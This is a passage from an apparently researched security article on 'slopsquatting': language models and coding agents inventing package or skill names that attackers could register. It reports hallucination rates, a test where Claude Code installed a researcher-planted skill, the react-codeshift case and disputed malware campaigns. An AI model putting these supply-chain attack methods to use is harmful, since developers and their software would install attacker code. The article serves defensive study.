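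All five models invented the same 104 names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. These names came up 2,699 times, or about 26 times each on average. Because each model saw each prompt only once, most of these repeats probably came from different questions. This suggests that some invented names recur when the wording changes, which partly fills the gap left by the word-for-word repeatability tests. Finding invented names was also cheap. Querying the models in Churilov's pipeline cost about $1,160, or roughly 50 cents for each of the 2,282 invented names it found.

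### Comparing 2023 with 2026

| Test | What the rate measures | Python | JavaScript or Node.js | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lanyado, 2023 | Share of questions | about 35% | about 20% | about 28% |
| Churilov, 2026 | Share of answers | 3.9–5.9% | 0.6–1.1% | 2.2–3.4% |
| Churilov, 2026 | Share of packages named | 4.4–6.0% | 1.7–2.9% | 3.6–5.0% |

Python had a higher rate of nonexistent packages than JavaScript in both tests, although Spracklen and colleagues had found the opposite in 2024. Measured as a share of questions or answers, the 2023 rate was six to nine times the later rate for Python and at least 18 times the later rate for JavaScript.

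Much of that gap may come from how the researchers questioned the models. Churilov's figures imply that the models named fewer than one package per answer on average. Lanyado asked only "how to" questions and always followed up by asking for more packages. If the 2026 models had named six packages in every conversation, and each had the same 3.6% to 5.0% chance of being invented, 20% to 27% of conversations would have included an invented package, which is close to the 2023 result.

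The figure of six is only an illustration, because the 2023 number is unknown. The newer models may well be more accurate than GPT-3.5, but the drop from 28% to about 3% doesn't measure the difference.

### Agents that can look things up

The models Churilov tested answered without searching, but coding agents can query a package registry and run install commands themselves. TrendAI, part of Trend Micro, examined Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and a version of Cursor connected to live package checks. It found that such tools reduce the number of invented packages but don't eliminate them. An agent may still fill a gap in its task with a plausible but invented package name.

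*Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) describes a test using skills, which are files of instructions that an agent can install to learn a task. The researchers created a harmless skill on GitHub under a name that models tended to invent. In a sealed-off test environment, Claude Code recommended a skill by that name. When the researchers told it to install the skill, it searched GitHub, found their planted copy and installed it.

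The same study found that models repeated some invented skill names in up to 7.8 out of 10 attempts. In one experiment, the 500 most common names accounted for 57% of all invented recommendations, so an attacker would not need to register very many names. In another demonstration, researchers used invented names to run their own code through popular AI assistants (Kovacs, 2026, *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism*).

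### Have attackers used invented names?

Churilov's list of the names that all the models invented became public by mistake on 30 April 2026 and stayed online until November. Churilov used the error to test whether publishing invented names leads people to register them, and this test provides the best evidence on registrations.

About 1% of the names were registered within six months, whether they had been published (1 of 104) or not (24 of 2,178). There was no rush to register the published names, but the test was too small to rule out a moderate effect. It could reliably detect only an increase from 1% to about 10.5% or more.

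Only one of the 25 registrations is known to have carried malware, and npm removed that package. Two others were empty. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the remaining 22, which could belong to attackers, researchers or programmers who liked the name. The study had no comparison group of equally plausible names that no model had suggested, so it can't show that any registrant got a name from a model, even in the malware case.

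The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the test, though the registries had since removed it. Models can therefore send users towards names that attackers have already used, but the attackers may have chosen those names for reasons unrelated to chatbots. More than half of the 104 shared names are one edit away from a real package's name, so an ordinary typosquatter could have picked many of those without consulting a chatbot.

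The case of react-codeshift has a much clearer link to AI. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Aikido researcher Eriksen describes finding this unregistered npm name in 237 GitHub repositories and claiming it on 14 January 2026. He traced every copy to one upload of 47 AI-generated skills in October 2025. The skills included instructions for agents to run react-codeshift with npx, which can download and run an npm package in one step. The name appears to blend two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod.

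Eriksen says new npm packages usually get 60 to 100 downloads from scanners on their first day and then none. His empty package got about 74 on the first day and then between one and four a day. He attributed the later downloads to agents following the skills, which is plausible, but they could also have come from curious people. There was no attacker, and nobody was harmed.

The case also differs from the attack Lanyado described, which needs a chatbot to give the same wrong answer twice. Here one mistake by a model was enough, because people then copied the file.

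The evidence linking real malware campaigns to AI is weaker. The security company Koi wrote that the attackers behind PhantomRaven, a malware campaign on npm, had chosen package names that AI assistants invent. Koi's examples are the names of real packages without a prefix such as "eslint-plugin-". A model could easily make that mistake, but so could a person, because the configuration files for these tools often use the shorter names, so the names alone don't show where the attackers got them.

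The evidence of slopsquatting is weaker still for a campaign in August 2026 that put nearly 800 malicious packages on npm. OpenSourceMalware headlined its account *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages*, but The Hacker News (2026) quoted OpenSourceMalware researcher Paul McCarty as saying only that the packages "appear to use" either slopsquatted names or randomly generated ones.

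Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* gave a simpler account of the same campaign, without mentioning hallucination. The attacker seemed to be generating accounts and packages automatically, combining terms such as "bigops" and "bnpl" with other words.

Dependency confusion may explain the August campaign better. OpenSourceMalware suspected that the campaign grew out of an earlier one, which The Hacker News described as a dependency confusion campaign. The malware also contained the web addresses of Russian financial companies. Many of the packages had version numbers starting with 35, and dependency confusion relies on high version numbers. Neither company's report shows a model recommending any of the package names.

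### Does the 2023 safety advice still work?

Lanyado's 2023 checks (creation date, downloads, comments and attached notes) work best against a fake package that an attacker has just published. *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist* (Churchill, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Softjourn whose coding agent recommended a malicious package under an invented name. The engineer saw that the project was a few days old and had almost no downloads, and didn't install it. The story is second-hand, but it comes closest of these accounts to the attack Lanyado predicted, and his checks would have stopped it.

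The advice is less useful when the wrong package has been around for years. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, gave a small Llama model 300 Python prompts, 105 of them designed to provoke mistakes. Their filter flagged 179 package names as hallucinated, but half of those already existed on PyPI. It flagged the existing ones because details such as the number of maintainers looked suspicious.

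That half probably overstates the model's mistakes. Of the 90 flags for existing packages, 36 were for "pil", the import name of the Pillow image package. The filter also collected import names, so some of those flags may have been for correct code. The same confusion could affect faiss, tabula, haystack, camelot and skimage, which would bring the number of doubtful flags to 54 of the 90.

The lookalikes can still mislead anyone who types the name from the code into an install command. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four of the names on PyPI and found that all four existed. One was tabula, which a model may suggest for extracting tables from PDF files. The user needs tabula-py for that, because tabula only formats text tables. Tabula's last release was in 2012, and its age would make it look more trustworthy to anyone who checked the creation date.

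Download counts can also mislead, since the empty huggingface-cli package was downloaded thousands of times. Comments are little help on npm or PyPI, which don't host user reviews. The attacker can write any notes attached to the package, and Spracklen and colleagues warn that a determined attacker can also set up fake documentation and a convincing GitHub project.

In 2024 Lanyado expanded his advice to include checking a package's maintenance record and community size, and running a security scan before use. These checks are harder for attackers to defeat, but they take time, and an agent that installs packages by itself will skip them unless somebody has built them in.

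A more direct check is to see which package the software's own makers recommend. ArangoDB's instructions, for example, would lead a user to arangojs. But official instructions can also be wrong. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen recalls following a real project's official documentation in July 2025 and getting an error because the package he was supposed to run did not exist.
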